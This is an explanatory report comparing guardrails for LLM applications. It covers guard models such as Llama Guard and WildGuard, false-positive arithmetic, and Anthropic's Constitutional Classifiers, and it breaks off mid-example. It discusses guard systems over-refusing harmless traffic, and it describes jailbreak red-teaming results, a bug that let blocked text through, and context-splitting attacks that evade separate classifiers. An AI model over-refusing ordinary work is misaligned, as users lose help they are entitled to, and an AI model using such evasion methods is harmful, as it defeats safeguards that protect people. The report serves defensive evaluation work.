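# Guardrails for LLM applications: classifiers, inference-time steering and structured reasoning pipelines compared

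## What a guardrail does, and three ways to build one

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text. Most people use one through an application, such as a customer-service chat, a search tool or a coding assistant. A guardrail is a safeguard that acts while the model is in use, in addition to what the model learned in training. It may block a message, replace an answer, alter the computation that produces the answer, or restrict the course of the conversation. The protected model is the one that answers the user and that the guardrail monitors or changes. A guardrail is based on a safety policy, a written list of what the application allows and forbids, often divided into categories of harm.

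Definitions of "guardrail" vary. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines one as an algorithm that takes objects such as a model's inputs and outputs and determines whether, and how, to act on them to reduce risk, which fits a filter. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys defences against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model break its safety policy. It also counts safeguards that work on the model's internal state while it answers. This report uses the wider sense because one of the three main ways to build a guardrail doesn't involve filtering.

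### What it adds to training

Developers already train their models to refuse harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats safeguards built into the model as a first line of defence and external safeguards during deployment as a second. The second is needed partly because attackers can defeat the first. The same report mentions a crowd-sourced exercise that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind write that current training techniques are not robust enough to suffice alone.

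The other reason is that a model's training is generic, while applications have rules of their own. Suppose a bank in the United States puts an assistant on its website, built on a model that another company trained. One customer has lost a debit card and asks how to block it, and the bank wants the assistant to answer. Another has $20,000 in savings and asks whether to move the money into a technology fund. The bank wants the assistant to decline that question politely and suggest a licensed adviser. A third person asks for help forging an identity document to open an account, and the bank wants the assistant to refuse outright.

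Developers already train models to refuse requests for help with forgery, but the savings question is harmless by any ordinary standard. A helpful model will tend to answer it, and the answer could get the bank into trouble. In *Between the Lines*, a paper from the asset manager BlackRock, Li, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain that US rules attach specific duties to investment advice and recommendations, which are roughly personalised calls to buy, sell or hold particular securities based on the recipient's finances and goals. Whether an exchange crosses that line depends on context and expert judgment. A chat can open with a factual question about what exchange-traded funds are and drift over several follow-ups into personal guidance, without any single message looking like a breach.

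A bank can still write its rule down. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset with its own list of risk categories, includes a trial category for financial advice that would serve as a first draft. It rules out recommendations tailored to an individual's situation or goals but allows general information about investing and neutral discussion of products. Enforcing the rule is harder. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested open-source guardrails on finance-specific material they had collected through red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard in order to measure it. The guardrails failed to detect most of the risks on the paper's list. An off-the-shelf, general-purpose guardrail therefore helps the bank with forgery but may do little about the technology fund.

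*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) provides an early measure of how much protection a guardrail adds. It tested the moderation checks in NVIDIA's toolkit of the same name on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model did most of the refusing itself, blocking 93% of a set of harmful requests without the checks. With checks on both input and output, the system blocked nearly 99% of them, but it also blocked 2% of the helpful requests.

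Published results often don't distinguish refusals by the guardrail from refusals by the model. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two, which is easy to do because a blocked request never reaches the model. In a text setting that a deployed system could face, the guardrail stopped 28 to 30 of 100 attacks and the protected models refused another 34 to 44, so the guardrail accounted for 41–45% of the refusals. Its share was 0% in a setting where the harmful material never reached its input, and 99% where the evaluators gave it information that no deployed guardrail would have. A system can therefore have a high refusal rate even if its guardrail contributes little, and a buyer who puts a weaker model behind the same guardrail may find that the system refuses far fewer attacks.

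### Where it can act

An input check runs before the protected model does. It can block the forgery request immediately, but it examines only the question, and a question about technology funds may well get an acceptable answer. An output check examines the answer itself. Wang and colleagues expect it to add more delay because it must wait for that answer, and an application that displays text word by word must either hold the words back or risk cutting off a reply halfway.

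A guardrail can work inside the model, between input and output. As the model processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations, which a guardrail can read or change. Both require access to the model's internals, which developers of closed commercial models do not normally give their customers. If our bank rents such a model, it cannot use this kind of guardrail unless the supplier installs it.

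A guardrail can also be a separate program that sits between the user and the model, keeps track of the conversation, and controls what passes in each direction. Rebedea and colleagues describe their toolkit as a proxy of this kind. This design suits rules about how a conversation develops, such as a rule against drifting gradually from explaining funds to recommending a particular fund. Other guardrails can enforce some of these rules if the developer gives them the full history instead of just the latest message.

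### The three families

*Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, May 2025), another NVIDIA study, sorted guardrails by how they work. Classifiers read text or the protected model's activations and return a label, such as "harmful", or a score, which the application then acts on. Inference-time steering changes the model's activations while it is answering to push it towards a behaviour such as refusing. Structured reasoning pipelines take each exchange through scripted steps, some of which may call a language model to interpret a message or draft a reply.

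The study cites one example of each family. The classifier is WildGuard, a guard model, which is a separate language model trained as a safety classifier. The steering example is a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues about a direction in a model's activations that governs refusal. That paper is research into how models work rather than a product. The pipeline is NeMo Guardrails, and all three people who wrote the study had also co-written the 2023 NeMo Guardrails paper.

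The division appears in a single sentence in the introduction to a study of whether guard models do better when they write out their reasoning first. That sentence also describes classifiers as the most widely used of the three. The study does not argue that the list is complete or that the families exclude one another, and in practice they overlap. A NeMo pipeline can contain a step in which a language model judges whether a message is acceptable, which makes that step effectively a classifier. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the protected model's activations. It works inside the model, as steering does, but belongs with the classifiers because it does not change the activations.

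Wang and colleagues instead classify guardrails along six dimensions. One is the stage at which the guardrail acts: before the model runs, during its computation, or after it has answered. Another is technique, which can be fixed rules, statistical models or full language models. NeMo Guardrails and Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, fall into the same categories on these two dimensions, since both use a language model to check inputs and outputs. The NVIDIA division separates them because NeMo Guardrails runs a scripted conversation, while Llama Guard returns a verdict.

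Dividing guardrails by type of detector is also common. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of a company that sells guardrails, compares moderation services from model providers, small text classifiers built on the older BERT family of language models, and large language models instructed to act as judges. All three are classifiers in the NVIDIA sense. The paper omits steering and pipelines, which is reasonable for a comparison of products that filter text. *guardscope* (2026), which covers systems that take actions as well as hold conversations, lists programmable toolkits, security frameworks that combine several detectors, dedicated classifier models, and guards that reason over a whole sequence of actions. It also omits steering, because it defines guardrails as things that screen inputs and outputs.

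The three-way division has one practical advantage over the alternatives, which is that it separates guardrails by what a developer must control. A text classifier requires only the messages. Steering requires access to the model's internals, and a pipeline requires control over the flow of the conversation and someone to write the script. These requirements may decide the bank's choice before anyone compares accuracy.

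### How to count the errors

Any of these guardrails will make mistakes, and for some policies mistakes are provably unavoidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves this for language models whose possible outputs include all finite strings of text. For such a model, a program that stops every violation and lets everything else through exists if and only if some algorithm can tell whether any given output breaks the policy. A ban on printing sixteen-digit numbers meets that condition. If a policy doesn't meet it, no guardrail can both stop every violation and allow everything else, however precisely the policy is written. The proof doesn't establish how often errors occur in practice, which has to be measured.

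Most classifiers compute a score, and the developer chooses a threshold, the score above which the guardrail acts. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful messages but also more harmless ones. If the threshold is badly placed, a guardrail can miss harmful messages even when its classifier is good. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a commissioned test of a commercial text-safety service, found that the service's risk scores perfectly separated harmful from harmless English messages about gambling harm, but its recommended actions missed 14.4% of the harmful ones.

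Four measures describe the result:

- Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guardrail flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.
- F1 combines precision and recall in one score, their harmonic mean: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It runs from 0 to 1, and a low value of either ingredient drags it down.

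Suppose a test set holds 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, and a guardrail flags 900 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. Recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 1%. Precision is 900 out of 910, or 98.9%, and F1 is 0.94, so the guardrail looks excellent on this test set.

Suppose the bank then runs the guardrail on 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 90 of the 100, along with 1% of the 999,900 harmless messages, which is about 10,000. Someone reviewing the flags would read around 112 messages for every real case. If the guardrail blocks automatically, about 10,000 customers with ordinary problems, such as lost cards and forgotten passwords, get a refusal. F1 on this traffic is below 0.02 because harmful messages are much rarer than in the test, even though the guardrail is the same.

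Statisticians know this as the base-rate problem. If r is recall, f the false-positive rate and p the share of messages that are harmful, then precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). With p at one in ten thousand, f decides almost everything:

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.38% | 90 | about 3,800 | 2.3% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |

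The lower two rates come from a real service. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that the first version of a classifier system at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, refused 0.38% of production traffic, which made it less practical to deploy. Its successor flagged 0.05%. Both figures include correct flags, but when harm is this rare they are close to the false-positive rate. Even at 0.05%, most flags in the bank's case would be wrong. For half of them to be right, the false-positive rate would have to drop to 0.009%, or about one harmless message in 11,000.

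Developers who run guardrails at scale give priority to limiting false positives. For the systems they red-teamed, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds to give a 0.1% refusal or flag rate on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how much protection remained. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of false-positive and false-negative errors, giving the heaviest weight to false positives on ordinary traffic.

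Test sets rarely have the same share of harmful messages as ordinary traffic. In Tuzhykov's study, about half the messages were harmful, and F1 on the English ones ranged from 0.92 to 0.96 across six categories. If only 1% of messages were harmful, a cautious lower bound on precision would be between about 8% and 20%. The bound is this low partly because the test was small. In three categories the service wrongly flagged none of the harmless English messages, but each category had little more than a hundred of them, so the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.2%. A guardrail with a rate of 0.05% would wrongly flag an average of one in 2,000 harmless messages, so a test with only a few hundred can't distinguish it from a much worse one.

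Precision is higher for the bank's investment rule because requests for advice are common. If 5% of a million messages ask for it, the guardrail with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate produces 45,000 correct flags and 9,500 false ones, a precision of 83%. The same guardrail can therefore be good enough for questions about the technology fund but produce too many false flags to be useful for forgery. False flags also do less harm when they lead to a polite redirection than when they freeze a customer's account.

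Kumar and colleagues argue that there is "no free lunch", meaning that any attempt to reduce missed harm must block more harmless messages, degrade answers or add delay. For one classifier with a movable threshold, reducing missed harm increases false alarms almost by definition. But a better-designed classifier can reduce both. Anthropic's later system flagged less ordinary traffic than its predecessor and held up better under red-teaming.

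Adding more checks is a cruder remedy, and it quickly raises the combined false-positive rate. Suppose the bank runs five checks, any of which can stop a message, and each has a false-positive rate of 2%, the figure from the early NeMo test. If their errors are independent, a harmless message passes all five with probability 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 0.904, so about 9.6% of harmless messages are wrongly stopped, or about 96,000 in a million. The combined rate is lower if the checks err on the same messages, falling to 2% if their errors overlap completely, but then the extra checks may not catch much more harm either. To keep the combined rate at 1% with five independent checks, each would need a false-positive rate of about 0.2%.

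## Llama Guard and WildGuard: small models that label text as safe or harmful

In December 2023, Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern for guard models, which read a conversation and write a verdict of a few words. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) calls this the prevailing design for safety classification. It puts current guards at 1 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which makes them small compared with the models that answer users.

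### From message to verdict

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) designed a four-part prompt for the model. The first part states the task, which is to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. The second is the safety policy, a numbered list of harm categories with a plain description of each. The third is the conversation, and the fourth specifies the form of the answer. The answer's first word must be "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line must list the numbers of the violated categories.

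The score comes from that first word. A language model computes a raw score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, then converts these scores into probabilities. The probability of "unsafe" in first position is therefore a ready-made measure of how harmful the model takes the text to be, and the application compares it with a threshold. Mistral's Shieldstral, a guard model from 2026, does the same with "yes" and "no". Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, give the calculation, where z is the raw score for each word:

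s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 0, s is 0.88. At their threshold of 0.5, the guard flags any text for which "yes" scores higher than "no". A bank that wanted fewer false alarms could raise the threshold to 0.9, and "yes" would then have to score about 2.2 higher than "no".

Suppose our bank puts Llama Guard in front of its assistant with Meta's six original categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The question about the lost card fits none of them, so the verdict should be "safe". The request for a forged identity document fits criminal planning, so the model should write "unsafe" and the category's number. The question about moving $20,000 into a technology fund also fits none of the categories, so it passes and the assistant answers it.

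Meta trained Llama Guard to judge text only against the categories listed in its prompt. In some training examples, Inan and colleagues removed from the prompt every category that the text violated and changed the correct answer to "safe". A model that fully learned this would label even a plainly criminal request safe if the list left out crime.

The bank can add a seventh category for personalised investment advice. It should probably add it to the check on replies, since customers are allowed to ask for advice and only a reply that recommends a fund would break the rule. It is less clear whether the model will apply an unfamiliar category well. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on a dataset that OpenAI had labelled under its own categories, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. Llama Guard scored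 0.837 with Meta's categories in the prompt, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 when the prompt also included two to four examples per category. OpenAI's own moderation service scored 0.856. But OpenAI's categories cover hate, violence, sex and self-harm, which were all in Llama Guard's training data. Investment advice is much less similar to that data, and the failures that Gehrmann and colleagues found on finance-specific material suggest that the bank should test the new category before relying on it.

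The bank could also ask the model about one category per call, as Inan and colleagues did to score categories separately. It could then set a different threshold for each category and be more cautious about flagging forgery, where real cases are rare, than about flagging investment advice. This requires running the model once per category for each text.

### Fourteen thousand examples, then eighty-seven thousand

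Llama Guard started as Llama 2 7B, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters. Inan and colleagues built its training data from the opening messages of conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. An internal Llama model wrote replies, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's in-house red team labelled both the messages and the replies. This produced 13,997 message-reply pairs, three quarters of which were used for training. The categories were very uneven in size, with 3,915 messages involving criminal planning, 166 involving guns and illegal weapons, and 89 involving suicide or self-harm.

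The model scored 0.945 on messages and 0.953 on replies in the quarter of the data held back for testing. It scored 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages that other researchers had labelled under a different definition, which was still better than the two commercial moderation services in the comparison. Scores on a maker's own test set can overstate how well a model works on other data, because the test set shares the maker's policy and data source.

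WildGuard followed in June 2024 from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, had noticed that open guard models handled direct requests tolerably but missed many jailbreaks. On their test set Llama Guard 2, Meta's second version, had an F1 of 85.6 on direct requests and 46.1 on adversarial ones. (Papers on guard models usually multiply F1 by 100.)

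WildGuard's training set contains 86,759 examples, made up of 48,783 single messages and 37,976 pairs of message and reply. Most of it is synthetic. GPT-4 wrote harmful requests in 13 categories, including private information and cyberattacks, along with harmless requests that look dangerous. An automated tool then turned some of both kinds into jailbreak-style prompts. The rest of the data came from real chat logs and older hand-written datasets. The base model was Mistral 7B, and training took about five hours on four GPUs.

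The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of model. When Rao and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, the base of the original Llama Guard, on the WildGuard data, it averaged 86.0 on five public benchmarks of harmful messages, compared with 74.4 for Llama Guard. Six different base models trained on the same data averaged between 85.9 and 87.0. Removing just the 1,888 messages from real chat logs, about 2% of the data, cut the F1 on ToxicChat from 70.8 to 60.5.

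Rao and colleagues also used WildGuard as a guardrail, checking messages and replies around an open model called Tulu 2. The share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, compared with 53.1% under Llama Guard 2. This somewhat overstates WildGuard's performance, because the test attacks came from the same research project as the tool that wrote its adversarial training examples, and so were of a familiar kind. With WildGuard, 0.4% of harmless messages were wrongly refused, but that is only one message out of 250. A version of Tulu 2 that had been through safety training against such attacks let only 2.3% succeed without a guardrail, and 0.7% with WildGuard added.

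### Why a refusal needs its own label

In a single run, WildGuard classifies whether a request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. If a customer asks a bank's assistant for a forged document and the assistant declines, the correct labels are a harmful request, a refusal, and a harmless reply.

A guard that classified text by topic alone would flag this exchange because it mentions forgery. The application would then replace a good refusal with another refusal and log a breach that never happened. In red-teaming, the same mistake would count the refusal as a successful attack.

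The opposite shortcut, treating every harmless reply as a refusal, also fails. Rao and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. One model explains the command and another declines to discuss violence. Both replies are harmless, so the shortcut counts both as refusals, even though the first answers the question. With this shortcut, Llama Guard 2, which has no refusal label, reached an F1 of 53.8 at detecting refusals, against 88.6 for WildGuard and 92.4 for GPT-4. A bank can use the refusal label to count how many customers asked something ordinary, such as how to block a card, that the assistant refused to answer.

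However, WildGuard doesn't output the category of harm, and the label "harmful" alone isn't enough to determine whether the bank's application should refuse outright or redirect the customer politely.

### Writing a verdict or computing one

Llama Guard and WildGuard are generative models that write their verdicts as text. They read from left to right, so they interpret each word using only the text before it. The alternative is an encoder, such as Google's BERT, which reads the whole text at once and interprets each word using the words on both sides. An encoder doesn't generate text, so developers attach a small output layer that turns its internal summary into one score per label.

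*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), by Jeon, Medler and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC, argues that encoders suit the task better because judging text requires understanding it but not generating it. Encoders are also much smaller. The ones in *JavelinGuard* (2025) have roughly 400 million parameters and took one to two hours to train on a single graphics processor. Meta's PromptGuard, one of the models compared in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), has 86 million parameters and sorts text into three classes to catch attempts to manipulate a model.

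In *RealGuard* (2026), generative guards that give their verdict directly took 29, 50 and 68 milliseconds per input for models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters respectively. Few customers would notice that delay. But *GLiNER Guard* (2026), which presents a family of encoder guards, argues that running a model of this size on every message is expensive at scale. Without a graphics processor, a generative guard can also take seconds per check.

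A standard encoder is less flexible than a generative guard. Its output layer has one output for each label it learned in training, so to add a new investment rule, the bank has to collect labelled examples and train the model again. A generative guard may need only another paragraph in its prompt. An encoder makes most sense for a stable rule and heavy traffic, or as the low-compute first stage of a cascade.

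### The guard models of 2025 and 2026

Since WildGuard, developers have mostly added languages, finer-grained labels and far more training data. Meta's newer models include Llama Guard 3, with versions of 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion and also accepts images. The table compares five open guard models.

| Guard model | Parameters | Languages | Verdict | Training examples |
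|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta, 2023) | 7 billion | English | Safe or unsafe, with six categories | 13,997 pairs, a quarter held back for testing |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) | 7 billion | Mainly English | Three yes/no judgements, no category | 86,759 |
| PolyGuard (2025) | 7 billion | 17 | WildGuard's three judgements, plus categories | 1.91 million |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba, 2025) | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | 119 | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with nine categories | 1.19 million |
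| Shieldstral (Mistral, 2026) | 3 billion | 12 | A score for one yes/no question | 54.1 million |

PolyGuard is a retrained version of Alibaba's general-purpose model Qwen2.5, according to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that uses PolyGuard as one of its judges. Qwen3Guard comes from the same Alibaba team as Qwen2.5 and introduces a "controversial" label for borderline cases. To find these cases, the team trained a strict and a lenient version of the guard on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples and applied the label wherever the two disagreed, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). An operator decides whether controversial text counts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

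Qwen3Guard also has a streaming version that combines the two designs by attaching a small output layer to a generative model. It labels each token of a reply as the protected model produces it, so the application can show the text as it is generated and still stop a harmful answer partway through. The Qwen3Guard Technical Report describes the loss of accuracy as modest.

*Introducing Shieldstral*, which Mistral published on 4 August 2026, describes a guard for text and images that runs on one graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Mistral built it for its own use, to screen training data and moderate its product Vibe, according to Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*. The operator supplies the rule as a question at run time. To teach the model to base its answer on the question, Calvi and colleagues paired the same harmful text with one question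 whose answer is yes and another, about a neighbouring harm, whose answer is no. Shieldstral averages 84.9 on their text benchmarks, level with gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI guard with 20 billion parameters that reasons before it answers.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (November 2026) classifies replies as they stream and averages 83.3 on English benchmarks. A separate guard checks incoming messages first, averaging 90.9 with 0.8 billion parameters and 92.1 with 4 billion.

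The Qwen team reports an average of 90.0 for the largest Qwen3Guard on seven English benchmarks of harmful messages, but that figure uses the better of the model's two modes, strict and loose, for each benchmark, whereas an operator has to pick one. Averaging the published scores within a single mode gives 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose, compared with 85.8 for WildGuard and 87.0 for PolyGuard. By this measure, over a year of work hardly improved the detection of harmful English messages, but it did make the models smaller. The smallest Qwen3Guard averages 84.7 in strict mode with less than a tenth of WildGuard's parameters. HaloGuard shows a clearer improvement, averaging 92.1 on the same benchmarks. Detection of harmful replies also improved more, with the largest Qwen3Guard scoring 83.6 in strict mode and WildGuard 79.9. In the Qwen team's tests, Meta's score on messages fell from 79.4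 with Llama Guard 3 to 75.9 with Llama Guard 4.

### Where guard models fail

An F1 score doesn't show how many harmful messages get through. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a competing guard, reports missed harmful messages and false alarms separately. On undisguised requests, Llama Guard 3 missed 43% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 missed 38% and wrongly flagged 7%, while NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety missed 10% and wrongly flagged 9%. All three did worse on replies shown without the user's request, missing 48% to 69% of the harmful ones. These miss rates make a "safe" label from any of the three fairly weak evidence that a text is safe.

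Guards can also make the opposite error and flag harmless text that resembles harmful text. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then measured the share of harmful prompts it caught. Google's ShieldGemma caught 80–95% when the harmless prompts were everyday instructions, but only 15–31% when they were look-alikes from a test called XSTest. WildGuard caught at least 97.5% throughout, probably helped by training data that includes harmless prompts modelled on XSTest's categories. But in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), both WildGuard and Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged more harmless prompts as the number of suspicious-looking words in them rose.

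Calvi and colleagues tested guards on categories outside their training. For each of 52 specific harms, the guard had to flag texts that contained that harm but not texts that contained a closely related one. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 97.8 on the promotion of suicide, a subject on Meta's list since 2023, and 0.0 on both kidnapping and health risks. Most of WildGuard's scores fell between 45 and 70, roughly what the test's design would predict, because a guard that flags every harmful text has perfect recall but 50% precision, and so an F1 of 67. An application that responds differently to different violations needs a guard that can distinguish between harms, which WildGuard was not designed to do.

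Scores also vary widely by language. In the Qwen team's tests on harmful messages, WildGuard scored 93.9 in English, 80.3 in Spanish and 17.3 in Arabic. The largest Qwen3Guard, in strict mode, scored 92.1, 88.9 and 88.4. Broad training data doesn't guarantee even coverage. Shieldstral's score drops from 91.4 in English to 77.9 in Arabic, one of its 12 official languages, and to 55.5 in Indonesian, which isn't one of them. An American bank with many Spanish-speaking customers would benefit from checking the Spanish scores as well as the English ones.

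Long conversations are especially difficult for the older guards. Llama Guard can accept several turns, but Inan and colleagues trained it on single exchanges and on sequences of at most 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. WildGuard's format allows only one request and one reply. Neither was trained on chats that drift from explaining funds to recommending one. Mistral trained Shieldstral on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, but still warns in its model card, *Shieldstral 1.0*, that very long documents can make the verdict less reliable.

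Some of the errors come from the labels. Three people judged each item in WildGuard's test set, and Rao and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.72 on whether a reply was a refusal, 0.55 on whether a request was harmful and 0.50 on whether a reply was harmful. GPT-4, which checked the labels on much of the training data, matched the human majority on 92% of requests but only 82% of replies.

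Automated judges agree even less. Jeon and colleagues had seven judges, including Llama Guard 3 and 4, label about 563,000 message-reply pairs. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.23 overall and 0.095 for one kind of multi-turn attack. For one version of their training data, they kept only the pairs that every judge labeled safe or at least five labeled harmful. This discarded 45% of the data, including the borderline cases that are most useful for training a guard.

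Part of the disagreement is about policy, and more careful labelling can't remove it. On Aegis, a benchmark with a cautious policy, the largest Qwen3Guard scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On the more permissive ToxicChat the order reverses, with 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose. The two modes differ only in how the operator treats borderline text, yet their scores differ by about 15 points. Gaps of two or three points between rival guards are therefore a poor basis for the bank's choice, especially as its borderline cases concern investment advice, which these benchmarks barely cover.

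## Constitutional Classifiers: a layered classifier system in production

Llama Guard and its successors cover many kinds of harm with moderate accuracy. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers initially had a much narrower focus, the making of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and were designed to withstand people who spend days trying to defeat them. Anthropic runs them on live Claude traffic and has published detailed figures on their overhead and failures.

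The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to almost any question in a restricted subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) illustrate the danger with a simplified project of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. They assume that each step succeeds 95% of the time with an unguarded model, which gives the whole project about an 8% chance. A guardrail might leave an attacker with full answers for 60% of the steps and half-detailed answers, which work 50% of the time, for the rest. The average step would then succeed 77% of the time, and the project about twice in a million attempts. Real steps aren't independent and a real attacker can ask follow-up questions, so this isn't a forecast, but it explains why Anthropic's tests count how many questions an attack can answer.

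### From a written policy to training data

A constitution here is a safety policy, written in ordinary language, that lists content to block and content to allow. The published example, on chemical weapons, restricts content such as advice on obtaining controlled chemicals and permits content about school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking.

A language model without safety training writes requests covering the lists of permitted and prohibited content, along with harmful and harmless replies, and another model removes accidental refusals. Anthropic expands this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and rewriting some as known types of jailbreak. An automated red-teamer adds more attacks, and contractors supply ordinary harmless questions. Sharma and colleagues found the list of permitted content essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests. It also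 made the classifiers harder to evade, presumably because a classifier that mistakes fewer harmless requests for harmful ones can use a lower threshold for blocking.

To restrict something new, Anthropic edits the constitution and generates new data. Our bank could likewise write its investment rule into a constitution that permits general explanations of funds and restricts personal recommendations. This would avoid most of the hand-labelling, although someone who knows the rules on investment advice would still have to check the generated examples.

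The first system used this data to train an input classifier, which reads the prompt, and an output classifier, which reads only the reply. At every token, the output classifier scores how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, based on the text so far. If the score passes the threshold, the application cuts the reply off. Sharma and colleagues checked 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts and found that harmful information had appeared before the cutoff in 117 of them (1.17%).

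### Two sets of results from 2025

The best-known results for the first system come from two versions of it. The first version, a prototype, covered all four kinds of weapon. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten restricted questions. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's, and no participant matched the unguarded model's detail on more than six.

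One report initially looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the replies, but a bug in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens afterwards.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was far too much for practical use. Anthropic then expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and built smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic when applied to the same subjects as the prototype.

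The familiar figures for added refusals and cost come from a version restricted to chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, which was not statistically significant according to Anthropic's announcement. The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Most of that cost came from reading prompts, because the average exchange in the traffic sample behind the estimate had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output.

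In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of the system focused on chemical weapons online for a week and invited the public to attack it. The system withstood the attacks for five days. In total, 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four got answers to all eight questions, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. The test was easier for attackers than a real attack would be, because participants got automatic feedback on their progress and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Even so, the prototype's success doesn't show that a version with tolerable refusal rates was equally robust.

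### Reading the reply together with the prompt

Separate input and output classifiers can miss harmful exchanges, because text that is harmless by itself can be harmful in context. For example, "Yes, I'd move all of it" is recognizable as investment advice only when read with the customer's question about putting $20,000 into a technology fund. Further red-teaming of the first system found successful attacks that exploited this weakness.

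Cunningham and colleagues closed this gap with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It scores the prompt, then rescores the exchange as the reply grows. They used the existing input classifier without special training and let it read the reply too. This raised the safeguard's compute use by 50%, because a model the size of Haiku now read the replies instead of a smaller one.

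To compare the designs, Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first system and set both it and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Red-teamers tried to obtain answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the rebuilt system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 attacks obtained answers to all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours to find.

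Attacks that get past the classifiers may also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attacks on the first system to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

### Why the cheap stage costs the most

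The next design was a cascade in which a small exchange classifier screens every exchange and a larger one examines only those that the first flags. Cunningham and colleagues could set the first threshold low because a flag at that stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal. They needed a low threshold because the second stage can't catch anything that the first lets through. If the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second confirms 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%.

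The first-stage model cost about a third as much to run as the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. Suppose it costs 1 unit per exchange and the second stage costs 3. For 100 exchanges:

- The first stage runs 100 times and costs 100 units.
- The second stage runs 10 times and costs 30 units.

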